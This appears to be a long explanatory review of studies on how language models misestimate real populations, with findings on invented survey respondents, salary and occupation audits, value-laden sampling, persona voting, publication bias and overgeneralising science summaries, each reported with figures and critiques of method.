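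The researchers measured the gap between the distributions of invented and real answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Question | Gemini, Colorado | GPT-4.1, Colorado | Gemini, Mississippi | GPT-4.1, Mississippi | Direction of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General health | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.021 | Too healthy, most clearly in Colorado |
| Income | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.102 | Not given |
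| Health insurance | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.178 | Too few uninsured |

The proportions of men and women were almost exactly right, and both models reproduced the broad contrast between the states, with Coloradans richer, more educated and healthier. Of the 14 questions, the models did worst on health insurance. Gemini gave too many people employer plans, and GPT-4.1 gave too many people Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes). Both gave too few of their invented people private insurance and left too few uninsured, with GPT-4.1 leaving none uninsured.

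Over-reporting is unlikely to explain that result, because American news and politics often discuss people without insurance, so a model that copied the text's proportions should include some. More likely, the model tends to give each invented person the most probable answer. In most groups the uninsured are a minority, so a model that did this consistently would leave them out everywhere. Anderson and colleagues note that the questions with the largest errors tended to have many possible answers or rare ones.

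The error on general health is also the opposite of what one would expect from dramatic stories about illness. It could come from a tilt toward pleasant answers, or from exaggerating Colorado's reputation as a healthy state. The error was clearest in Colorado, which fits the second explanation, but GPT-4.1 also overstated health in parts of Mississippi, which fits the first. Two states aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

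Anderson and colleagues then reweighted the invented people to match census counts of age, sex, race, income and education in each neighbourhood. In Colorado, the resulting neighbourhood rates of fair or poor health correlated with official estimates at 0.77 for GPT-4.1 and 0.74 for Gemini, compared with 0.83 when the researchers started from real survey answers. In Mississippi both models did slightly better than the real survey, at 0.86 and 0.87 against 0.83. The models therefore preserved which places were less healthy, even where they made everyone too healthy. Part of this agreement comes from the census, because the real counts of older and poorer residents are already good predictors of where health is worse. The same procedure didn't work for insurance, since reweighting can't add uninsured people who were never in the data. For GPT-4.1 the correlations were −0.08 in Colorado and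 0.03 in Mississippi.

### A right average and a right spread

A model can be right about a population's average and wrong about its spread. If a model gave every American the median income, its average would be reasonable, but it would leave out poor and rich people. A model can also get the overall spread right but put the wrong people at each end, for instance by making 20-year-olds richer than 50-year-olds. To tell someone whether they are typical for their age, a model also has to be right about their age group.

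*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with those in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes. The study used answers from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States between 1995 and 2018, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. It divided 26,981 respondents into 687 groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The researchers gave the models an imitation interview in which a person stated these details, and the models had to supply the person's answer to the final question.

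Most of the models' answers were mediocre or worse on the study's scale. A simple statistical formula based on the same personal details did better, and shuffling the real answers at random did only slightly worse. The models' answers also varied too little between groups. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, two groups' answers about happiness typically differed by 0.115 in the survey and by 0.033 for Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The further a group's real answers were from a model's average answer, the worse the model did. In the strongest cases, this distance alone accounted for 93% to 95% of the variation in error.

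Boelaert and colleagues report that the models' answers combined strong bias with low variance, and that the direction of the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. They call this combination "machine bias". Earlier critics had mostly worried that models would favour the views of particular social groups. If the people who write most online dominated the models' answers, those answers should match the same groups best on every topic. The finding therefore counts against a simple explanation based on who writes, although it is weaker evidence about which events they choose to write about.

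### Measuring whether the right groups differ

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced the machine-bias results and added newer models. They split the problem into three measures, all based on the distance between two sets of answers. For ordered answers such as "very happy" and "quite happy", the distance counts how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With four possible answers, moving everyone by one step is a distance of one third.

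Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's answers in the model and in the survey. Adaptability compares the typical difference between two groups in the model with the typical difference in the survey. It is 0.5 if the model's groups differ half as much as the real ones, or twice as much. Structure measures whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model, using a rank correlation with negative values set to zero. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

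The researchers illustrate this with three imaginary groups, A, B and C, whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three imaginary models each match the whole population's answers perfectly.

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves A and C further apart | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
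| Swaps the answers of B and C | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real models looked most like the first and third rows. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and elicitation method, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Many of these versions had extra training on German or Mexican answers, which brought no consistent improvement. An accuracy of 0.83 is poor, because giving every group the survey's average answer would score between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and would match or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. Plečko and colleagues found the same weakness with different surveys and a different score, so neither scoring formula is likely to have created it.

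Unmodified models made groups too similar in 43 of 52 combinations. In the other nine, all on religious attendance or trust, they made groups too different, and the structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine. A model can therefore respond strongly to a person's age or marital status and still get the effect wrong. If developers noticed only that their model's invented people were too alike and trained it to vary them more, they might just produce more such errors.

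The overall scores of some unmodified models, when they wrote out full answers, show how uneven the results are:

| Model | Happiness | Political ideology | Religious attendance | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
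| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that the researchers tested in August 2026, improved on GPT-3 for three of the four questions. Its 0.73 on religious attendance requires a structure score of at least 0.38, far above the median. When the researchers repeated the comparison within subsets such as each age group or country, Terra was better than GPT-3 at matching which groups resemble each other (structure) in 109 of 120 cases, but better at matching how far apart they are (adaptability) in only 25. The two models differ in too many ways to say what caused this.

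The survey's small groups limit how high a model can score. Its 26,981 respondents are divided into 687 groups, averaging about 39 people each, so the groups differ partly by chance. If 30% of people were very happy, 50% quite happy, 17% not very happy and 3% not at all happy, two random groups of 39 would typically differ by about 0.06. Removing chance differences of that size would still leave most of the gap between the survey's 0.115 and Mixtral's 0.033. But chance also affects which groups look alike, so even a perfect model would score below 1 on structure.

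The results here also depend on how answers are elicited. Adaptability changed the most between reading the probabilities of the answer letters and having the model write out an answer. The researchers advise against comparing it across the two methods.

On the happiness question, "Taking all things together, how happy are you?", the smallest model has the best overall score in the table. All the unmodified models made groups too similar, by either method. Median accuracy was 0.86 for written answers, which means an average error equivalent to moving 42% of a group by one step, for example from "quite happy" to "very happy". The measure doesn't show the direction of the error, so a model that answered as if everyone were cheerful could get the same accuracy as one that answered as if everyone were miserable.

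## When a model's "average" drifts toward the ideal

Selective writing is only one thing that could consistently skew a model's picture of ordinary life. Its estimates might also lean toward amounts that seem good. It would then describe people as exercising more and drinking less than they do, even if it had learned from perfectly representative text. The idea comes from psychology experiments, which suggest that people do something similar.

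### What people mean by "normal"

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 online participants about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day or lies told in a week. Some participants guessed the average, others gave the ideal, and the rest gave a "normal" amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for normal, so "normal" was 58% of the way from the average to the ideal. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. One exception was romantic partners in a lifetime, where the normal number (8.47) was above both the average (8.04) and the ideal (4.25).

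In another experiment, participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. They then used a slider to show the length of either a normal tool or an average one. The grades pulled their answers toward the best length when they were asked for a normal tool, but not when they were asked for an average one. People can apparently keep track of an average and still think of something better as normal.

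In 2020, Bear and other psychologists tested what comes to mind when people think of an example. They showed 1,200 participants 100 amounts of time spent "flubbing", an invented activity, with a health grade for each. Participants then gave the first number of minutes that occurred to them. This was higher than their estimate of the average when long times earned the best grades, and lower when short times did. The formula that best fitted the answers was:

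chance that amount *x* comes to mind ∝ how common *x* is × *e*^(value of *x*)

This has the same form as the formulas for mentions in text and for preference training, but the weight is a person's own sense of what is good. A skewed answer alone is therefore not enough to tell whether writers' interest, raters' approval or a preference of this kind caused it.

### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave language models almost the same test in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They propose that a model's samples mix what is statistically common with what the model treats as ideal. They first posted the study in 2024 under a different title, and an April 2025 revision is called *A Theory of LLM Sampling*.

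The researchers told GPT-4 about a hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it. They drew the hours from a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people were between 30 and 60. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D-. In one version, more hours earned better grades, in another, fewer hours did, and in a control, the best grades went to hours near the average. They then asked the model to pick a sample number and, separately, to give the average. They ran each version 100 times.

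GPT-4 gave the average correctly in every version, to within a tenth of an hour. Its samples averaged 46.7 hours when more was better and 36.5 when less was better, but 45.0 in the control. Without grades, or with random ones, the samples showed no significant shift. Other models gave these average samples:

| Model | Fewer hours graded best | Control | More hours graded best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
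| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |

Mixtral's samples rose slightly when fewer hours were better, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The size of the shift also varied a lot. With the average raised to 445, GPT-4's samples averaged 489 with a high ideal and 442 with a low one. With the average at 545, they averaged 549 with a high ideal and 514 with a low one.

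The psychologists' formula gives a sense of how strong these shifts are. If value rises steadily by *k* per hour, the formula moves the average of a bell curve by *k* times the square of its standard deviation, which is 225 here. To lower the average of GPT-4's samples by 8.5 hours, each ten-hour reduction would have to multiply an amount's original frequency by about 1.5. The rise of 1.8 hours needs a factor of only 1.08 per ten hours. The models also may not have sampled from the whole curve, since GPT-3.5's samples had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 hours, compared with 15 for the numbers in the prompt.

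Sivaprasad and colleagues write that only the ideal changed between versions, but the published prompts differ in other ways. In one, doctors advise patients to glub as much as possible, and in another they warn of serious health risks. The control doesn't mention health. The model also had to pick a number "to represent" glubbing hours, which could reasonably mean a good example. That wording can't fully explain the shift, which remained when the researchers asked for one person's hours and told the model to follow the distribution. The samples then averaged 47.8 and 42.9.

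### What the invented hobby rules out

Nobody had written about glubbing before the experiment, so writers can't have over-reported people who do very little of it. The model had all 100 numbers in the prompt and could state their average, but its samples still shifted when the grades and the doctors' advice changed. Value-laden sampling may therefore skew answers independently of selective writing about a topic.

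The model could still have learned this habit from its training text. Writers who need an example often choose a good one, and when doctors warn about something, they usually go on to recommend a low amount. A model could learn these patterns from passages about alcohol and sugar, then apply them to glubbing. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) leaves open how much of the ideal comes from the training text and how much from preference training.

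The experiment also doesn't show how much of an error on a real topic comes from values, because the model was trained on what people chose to write about that topic, and their choices could contribute to the error.

### Five hundred real quantities

The second test covered 500 real quantities in ten areas, including health, school, money and travel. For each quantity, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and simply the amount. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. After they removed failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were the same, 444 remained. For 304 of these, or 68%, GPT-4's answer when asked simply for the amount was on the ideal side of its average.

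Across the models tested, this share ranged from 54% for the smallest Llama 2 to 78% for the largest Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. That training raised the share by 3 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs of Llama models compared. But most of the models leaned toward the ideal even without it, so preference training can't be the only cause.

In this test, the average and the ideal both came from the model's own answers. The researchers didn't check either against a real population or count how often people write about each amount, so a sample that differs from the model's stated average could be closer to the real average.

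The test also assumes that without any pull toward the ideal, half the samples would fall on each side of the average. That is wrong for many everyday quantities, because a few people with very high amounts raise the average above what is typical for most people. Suppose six people in ten have two sugary drinks a week and the other four have 20. The average is 9.2, but the most common amount is two. A model that answered "two" would count as moving toward an ideal of zero, even though it only gave the most common amount.

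Models may be especially prone to this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that training a model to follow instructions makes it worse at giving varied answers, even when it can describe the right distribution. If a model keeps returning the most common amount, its samples will tend to look better than average where less is better. They should look worse than average where more is better, as with exercise or reading, but the 68% figure combines both kinds of quantity. This objection doesn't apply to the glubbing test, because its bell curve is symmetrical.

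The comparison with humans has a more basic problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 40 quantities from the 2020 psychology study, and in the temperature-0 run, every sample was between 2 and 4, whatever the unit. GPT-4 gave 3 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, 3 for minutes a day on social media and 4 for calories a day. The published sample prompts for these quantities are phrases rather than questions, so they may not have made the task clear to the model.

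Yet these answers appear to support the theory. The average and the ideal differ for 33 of the 40 quantities, and a model that always answered "3" would be on the ideal side of the average for 24 of those 33, or 73%. If the same fault affected the larger test, it could explain the 68% without any preference for good outcomes.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that GPT-4's shifts and people's had a correlation of −0.02, and conclude that models and humans have different ideals. That comparison used a run at a higher temperature, but most of its samples were also close to 3, including 3.7 calories a day. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about ideals. The ideals do differ, since GPT-4's ideal was zero for 19 of the quantities and people's mean ideal was zero for only one. For the share of high school students who drink, people's ideal was 13.7% and GPT-4's was zero.

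### Recovery times and typical teachers

GPT-4 also acted as a doctor in the study, estimating how many weeks a patient with four given symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate was shifted from its own average toward its ideal, usually meaning a faster recovery. For fever, chills, shortness of breath and skin sores, it gave 4.1 weeks as the average, 2.5 as the ideal and 2.7 as its estimate. But most of the shifts were half a week or less, and many of the averages ended in .5, as if GPT-4 had given a range such as two to three weeks. Rounding could explain some of the small differences.

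A third test used descriptions from Bear and Knobe to examine what GPT-4 treats as a typical member of a category. The model rated six descriptions in each of eight categories, from 0 to 7, for how average, ideal and prototypical they were. One describes a 25-year-old teacher who inspires every student to succeed and has almost single-handedly raised their test scores. GPT-4 rated her 1 as an average teacher and 6.5 as a prototypical one. It rated a two-month European tour with a private limousine 0 as an average vacation and 5.5 as a prototypical one.

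When the researchers combined the "prototypical" rating with two similar ones, the combined rating was on the ideal side of the average in 39 of 46 cases. The correlation with people's shifts was 0.33. One of the added ratings was for whether each description was a "good example", which invites a judgement of quality. Still, the results suggest that a model could accurately estimate what most teachers are like but choose a much better one when a user asks for a typical teacher. The test used ratings, so it doesn't show whether the model would invent such a person.

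### Where the two explanations disagree

Value-laden sampling and selective writing would both lead a model to overstate how much people exercise. In the first case, the model favours healthy amounts. In the second, it has learned from stories about marathons and dramatic weight loss. We therefore can't tell from an overestimate which of the two caused it.

Drinking is a more useful test because the two explanations predict opposite errors. Writers describe addiction and wild parties more readily than a single glass of wine with dinner, so selective writing should make a model overestimate how much people drink, while value-laden sampling should make it underestimate. The same goes for screen time, if people write mostly about excessive use, and for affairs and crime. Value-laden sampling would also predict the error in the invented residents of Colorado, who were healthier than the real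 ones. It fits less well with the finding that the direction of models' errors on attitude surveys varied randomly between topics.

People don't always lean toward the ideal either. In the 2020 study, participants estimated that a fraternity member has 11.1 drinks in a weekend on average and gave 6.6 as the ideal, but their sample answers averaged 15.6. A vivid stereotype may have influenced those answers more than what participants thought was good.

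Both causes could also act at once and cancel out. Suppose 10% of adults drink heavily and writers mention each of them five times as often as any other adult. Heavy drinkers would fill about 36% of mentions. If the model's preference for healthy behaviour makes it give each of those mentions a quarter of the weight of other mentions, the share falls to about 12%. A researcher who checked only the final answer would find it nearly right. But the model could greatly overstate heavy drinking when a user asked for a realistic story and the preference for healthy behaviour no longer applied.

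The wording of a user's question should also matter. In the glubbing test, the models gave the right average when the researchers explicitly asked for it, and only their samples shifted toward the ideal. The theory therefore predicts less drift when someone asks for average screen time than when they ask how long a typical person spends on a phone.

### A mixed result in 2026

*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an informal rerun from May 2026, found much weaker evidence for the theory. It tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 25 everyday quantities, ten times each. The samples moved toward the ideal for 11 of them, strongly so for sleep and for fruit and vegetables. For sugary drinks, they moved away from the ideal by slightly more than the distance between the average and the ideal. Changing the temperature made little difference. In a version of the glubbing test, the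 model showed almost no shift when instructed to ignore the grades.

The rerun also compared answers about 24 quantities with outside statistics, which the original study hadn't done. The sample was closer to the real figure than the model's stated average for ten quantities, further away for eight and no different for six. For this model, asking for the average was no more accurate than asking for a sample. The original study also used models from 2024 or earlier, so neither test shows whether the newest models lean toward the ideal.

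## Salaries, careers and the chance of success

Selective writing and a lean toward the ideal should both make a model overestimate salaries, since journalists write more about founders and film stars than about payroll clerks, and nearly everyone would rather earn more than less. These estimates are easy to check because official statistics cover the pay of hundreds of occupations. Models can also learn from these statistics, which are a better source on pay than stories are.

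### Chief executives and everyone else

In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent American workers in 41 occupations. Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers reported over 1.5 million profiles, though 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek comes to about 1.27 million. They compared the profiles with official 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

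The models ranked the occupations by pay in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order). But all four greatly overstated the pay of chief executives. GPT-4's median was 132% above the official one, or about 2.3 times as high, and Gemini's was 1,425% above, or about 15 times as high.

Rank correlations ignore the size of errors, so a model that doubled every salary would still score 1. The researchers also chart the salaries of ordinary occupations, but draw no general conclusion about whether the estimates for these are too high or too low. The audit is therefore good evidence of inflated salary estimates at the top, but not for jobs such as nursing or bus driving.

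One plausible reason for the error on chief executives is that the news mostly covers the heads of large listed companies, while most firms are small. The audit didn't measure news coverage, so this is unconfirmed. Coverage also can't easily explain why Gemini's figure is more than six times GPT-4's, since both models were presumably trained on much the same news. The two figures may describe different kinds of firm, because the prompt asked only for a chief executive in the United States, which could mean the head of a ten-person company or of a multinational.

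The definitions of pay may not match either. The official figures are the usual weekly earnings of full-time employees, scaled up to a year. They leave out self-employed people, and probably most share awards and annual bonuses, which make up much of the pay at large companies. A model that counted these awards and bonuses as salary would give a higher figure than the official one, even if it was right about what the employees receive. In most other jobs, weekly wages are nearly all of the pay, so the mismatch should matter much less.

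### One typical worker per job

When the models in the audit invented many workers in one occupation, such as engineers, they mostly produced much the same person every time instead of varying them as much as real workers vary. The table shows how many of the invented workers in the median occupation belonged to that occupation's most common group.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common racial or ethnic group |
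| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

Real occupations are often lopsided too, but less so. On a standard measure of variety, an even split between men and women scores 1 and a single-sex occupation scores 0. Real occupations average 0.66, equivalent to a split of 83% to 17%. Gemini averaged 0.45 (about 91% to 9%) and Mistral averaged 0.15 (about 98% to 2%). The researchers used each model's default temperature, so a lowered setting didn't cause the collapse.

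In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender among the invented workers was the opposite of the real one. A model that always chose the most common kind of real worker would exaggerate majorities but never reverse them. Twenty of the reversals turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of American chefs but were 59% to 100% of the invented ones. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that the models' developers overcorrected in these cases when trying to make the output more diverse.

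Averaged over all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Part of the White shortfall arises because official statistics can count one person as both Hispanic and White, while the models gave almost everyone a single label. The four gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero, so double labels could account for about a third of the shortfall. However, they can't explain why 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

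The models also left out most or all of the pay gap between men and women. Across the 25 occupations with official figures for both sexes, the median gap is $7,592 a year in men's favor. The models' median gap was zero for three of them and $750 for Gemini. This could be because developers train models against discrimination, or simply because the models attach one salary to each job title. The audit compares only medians, so it doesn't test the spread of pay within a job.

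### A higher estimate for the same job

Artificial intelligence gets more excited coverage than most fields. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models overestimate pay for AI jobs. The data came from forms that American employers file to hire skilled workers from abroad. Each form gives a prevailing wage, which is the going rate for an occupation, area and level of experience. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry, wage level and full-time status.

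Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then estimated the annual salary for each job. The researchers gave them the title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions, but withheld the employer, wage, wage level and AI label. The estimates averaged 11.03% too high for AI jobs and 3.51% too high for the matched jobs. Unlike the survey benchmark's scores, these signed errors distinguish overestimates from underestimates. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for the matched jobs.

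Matching can miss differences between jobs, so the researchers also swapped titles. For 495 pairs of one AI job and one non-AI job, the models estimated each job's salary under both titles, with every other detail unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%, but the AI jobs in these pairs had prevailing wages only 2.66% higher. Dividing 1.1017 by 1.0266 gives 1.0732, so the estimates with an AI title were 7.32% higher than the real premium would justify.

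However, prevailing wages may understate that premium. They depend mainly on occupation, area and level, and the researchers had already matched the jobs on occupation, state and level, so a job's title could make little difference. Employers must pay at least the prevailing wage but can pay more, so the 3.51% may not be an overestimate of real pay. If they pay AI specialists well above the prevailing wage, the models' premium could be close to what people receive. The models also weren't given the wage level, and could reasonably have taken an AI title as a sign of a more senior job.

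Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the error came from enthusiasm for AI in the training text, preference training, and the instructions that tell a chatbot it is an AI assistant. They compared models' answers with official records but didn't measure the training text, so the experiment can't separate these causes. It does show that a few words in a title can move an estimate by a tenth.

When the researchers asked the same models for the five best or most promising options, AI appeared in 61% of the lists about careers and in nearly every list about what to study. Across all topics, AI was usually listed first when it appeared. The researchers don't call this an error, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and questions about what is most promising "right now" invite fashionable answers.

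In a third experiment, which had a clearer standard, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college program awarded in a year. They overestimated AI programs by about 28% more than similar computing programs. The excess fell to about 15% for programs with a record from the previous year, so some of it may arise because the size of new programs is hard to guess.

### The usual rate and the right rate

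Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for the mean wage in each occupation in 2024 and told it to use an official source. The average error was $101 a year, and 99.8% of answers were within 10% of the official figure. This tests whether the model can look up a number, not what it learned from its training text. The official figures also leave out bonuses, shares and differences between employers.

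Many users ask about kinds of pay that official tables don't cover. OpenAI found that 11% of the messages about pay concerned a role at a particular company and 18% concerned earnings from running a business. The earnings of a self-employed cleaner or video maker depend on prices, costs and the number of customers. Stories about people who earn six figures from a side business are easy to find, and there is no official wage to compare them with.

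Freelance rates are a similar case. In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025) gave eight models 60,000 real profiles from a freelancing website and asked for the right hourly rate. The freelancers' own rates averaged $23.60. The models' averages ranged from $30.72 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which is 30% higher, to $45.77 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which is 94% higher. The models' rates were higher than the freelancers' in all six types of work.

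That may reflect poor knowledge of the market or deliberate advice to charge more. The "right" rate can be higher than the usual one if freelancers undercharge. Freelancers' listed rates don't show what clients paid or how many hours the freelancers worked. A freelancer who followed the advice might earn more per hour but get fewer jobs, and the study didn't test this.

For American profiles, GPT-4o suggested rates averaging $71.12, 21% above the freelancers' own average of $58.76. For Filipino profiles, it suggested an average of $19.07, 54% above the freelancers' own $12.41. American freelancers charged 4.7 times as much as Filipino ones, but GPT-4o suggested only 3.7 times as much, so it adjusted for location but not by enough. This may be because most of its training text about freelance pay concerned rich countries, but that is a guess, since Cohen and colleagues didn't examine the text.

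They found no difference between otherwise identical profiles with men's and women's names. FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025), by contrast, describes experiments by Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues in which five models suggested lower salaries to women seeking negotiation advice. The results may differ because a freelancer's profile lists skills and experience that can determine the rate, while a short request for advice leaves more room for the user's sex to affect the answer.

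### Young, educated and cheerful

Models favour well-educated professionals when they choose a person's job themselves, rather than being given one by researchers as in the occupational audit. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to imagine the person behind each one. The invented people averaged 28 to 32 years old. Most lived in large American cities and worked in fields such as finance, technology, design, research and health care.

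The models weren't inventing people from nothing, and the questionnaires may have affected the ages. GPT-4o had filled them in earlier while imitating students aged about 19. But students' personalities don't explain why so few of the invented people drove buses or worked in shops. On gender, the models had no common picture at all:

| Model | Women | Men | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 89% |
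| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 22% | 78% | 99% |

Most of GPT-4o's remaining people were non-binary. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the occupational audit, where White workers were underrepresented. The two studies mostly used different models, and they also asked for different things. A job title may lead a model to produce the groups that people associate with that job, while a personality test leaves the model to fall back on a default person. Neither result is a good guide to what a model would estimate if asked how many White people live in the United States.

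Adding detail can make invented people less realistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with personas whose age, sex, race and state came from census data. Models then added facts such as income and education, followed by opinions and hobbies. In the most detailed version, they wrote a free-form description. One sample persona is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan with an income of $185,000. The researchers had models vote as these people in presidential elections, with 1,000 personas per state.

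When Llama 3.1 wrote the personas and cast the votes, the bare census profiles came closest to the real 2024 result. Each layer of model-written detail moved the vote to the left, until the Democrats won every state, including the 31 that Donald Trump actually won. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the training text and the models could presumably have named the winners. Most of the other models tested also leaned left, but one, Yi-34B, leaned strongly right.

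The descriptions became more cheerful as they grew longer. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was mostly missing. Li and colleagues suspect that this tone skewed the votes, though they didn't test whether the same personas would vote differently if their descriptions included some misfortune. Their method of collecting votes could also have magnified a small lean if the model always picked each persona's likelier party.

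The models leave out hardship, whereas we would expect them to exaggerate it if they copied the over-reporting of crime, illness and disaster. The omission fits better with a preference for pleasant answers, or with the kind of text the prompt resembles. Profiles of people, such as staff pages and author biographies, rarely mention debt or divorce. If models imitate these profiles, they are still copying selective writing, but a kind that favours success over drama.

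### Experiments that nobody writes up

Publication bias also makes success overrepresented in scientific papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of this bias. In a sample of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Yet over 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved.

The clearest comparison uses Registered Reports, a format in which a journal commits to publishing a study whatever the result. In psychology, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. If selection caused the whole difference, a positive result would have a selection weight of about 31.

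Part of that weight comes from researchers who never write up their failures. In one set of American social science experiments, about two-thirds of null results (those that found no effect) never became a paper. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites the same research as finding that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up. If a third of null results and about 93% of strong ones became papers, the weight at this stage would be nearly three. Journals' choices could add to it, as could researchers who try several analyses until one gives a positive result. Registered Reports may test riskier ideas, in which case the true weight is below 31.

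Chauhan proposes another measure, the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. The gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points, and all three estimates are rough. The measure combines unpublished null results with false positive findings, so a field could publish every null result and still have a gap if many of its positive findings were wrong. Chauhan also argues that AI systems that do research would more than double the distortion, but that figure is the product of three assumed values and was not tested on any system.

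### Would a model overrate a failed trial?

A model trained on these papers might overestimate how often experiments succeed. But its training data also includes many business articles and introductions to papers that cite the statistic that most drugs fail. If a user asks how likely a new drug is to be approved, the model may simply repeat that statistic. The bias is more likely to show when a user describes a particular drug and asks whether it will work, because the description resembles the opening of a paper, and most papers end with a positive result.

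Lee proposes to test this with 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry. Researchers would give models what was known at the start of each trial, such as the drug, disease and design, and ask for the probability that the trial would succeed. Lee predicts that the models will overestimate this probability for trials that failed. The paper reports no results.

Testing the prediction also requires comparing the model's average estimate across all trials with the actual success rate. Estimates for failed trials alone can look optimistic even when the model has the overall rate exactly right. If 40% of the trials succeeded and a model gave every trial a 40% chance, for example, its average for the failed trials would still be 40%. Lee's main measure can miss real optimism, because it depends only on whether successful trials get higher probabilities than failed ones. A model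 that added 20 points to every estimate would get the same score. The researchers would also need trials whose results came out after the model's training, since earlier results might have been in its training data.

Such a test would still leave out the text. To include it, Lee suggests comparing branches of medicine to see whether models are more overconfident where the published record is more one-sided. The same approach could work for new businesses, using company registers instead of trial registries and press coverage instead of journals.

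### Summaries that claim more than the study

Models can also exaggerate findings in the text they are summarizing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity or group, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

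The odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100, 65 of its summaries had one after a simple request, and 80 did after a request to avoid inaccuracies.

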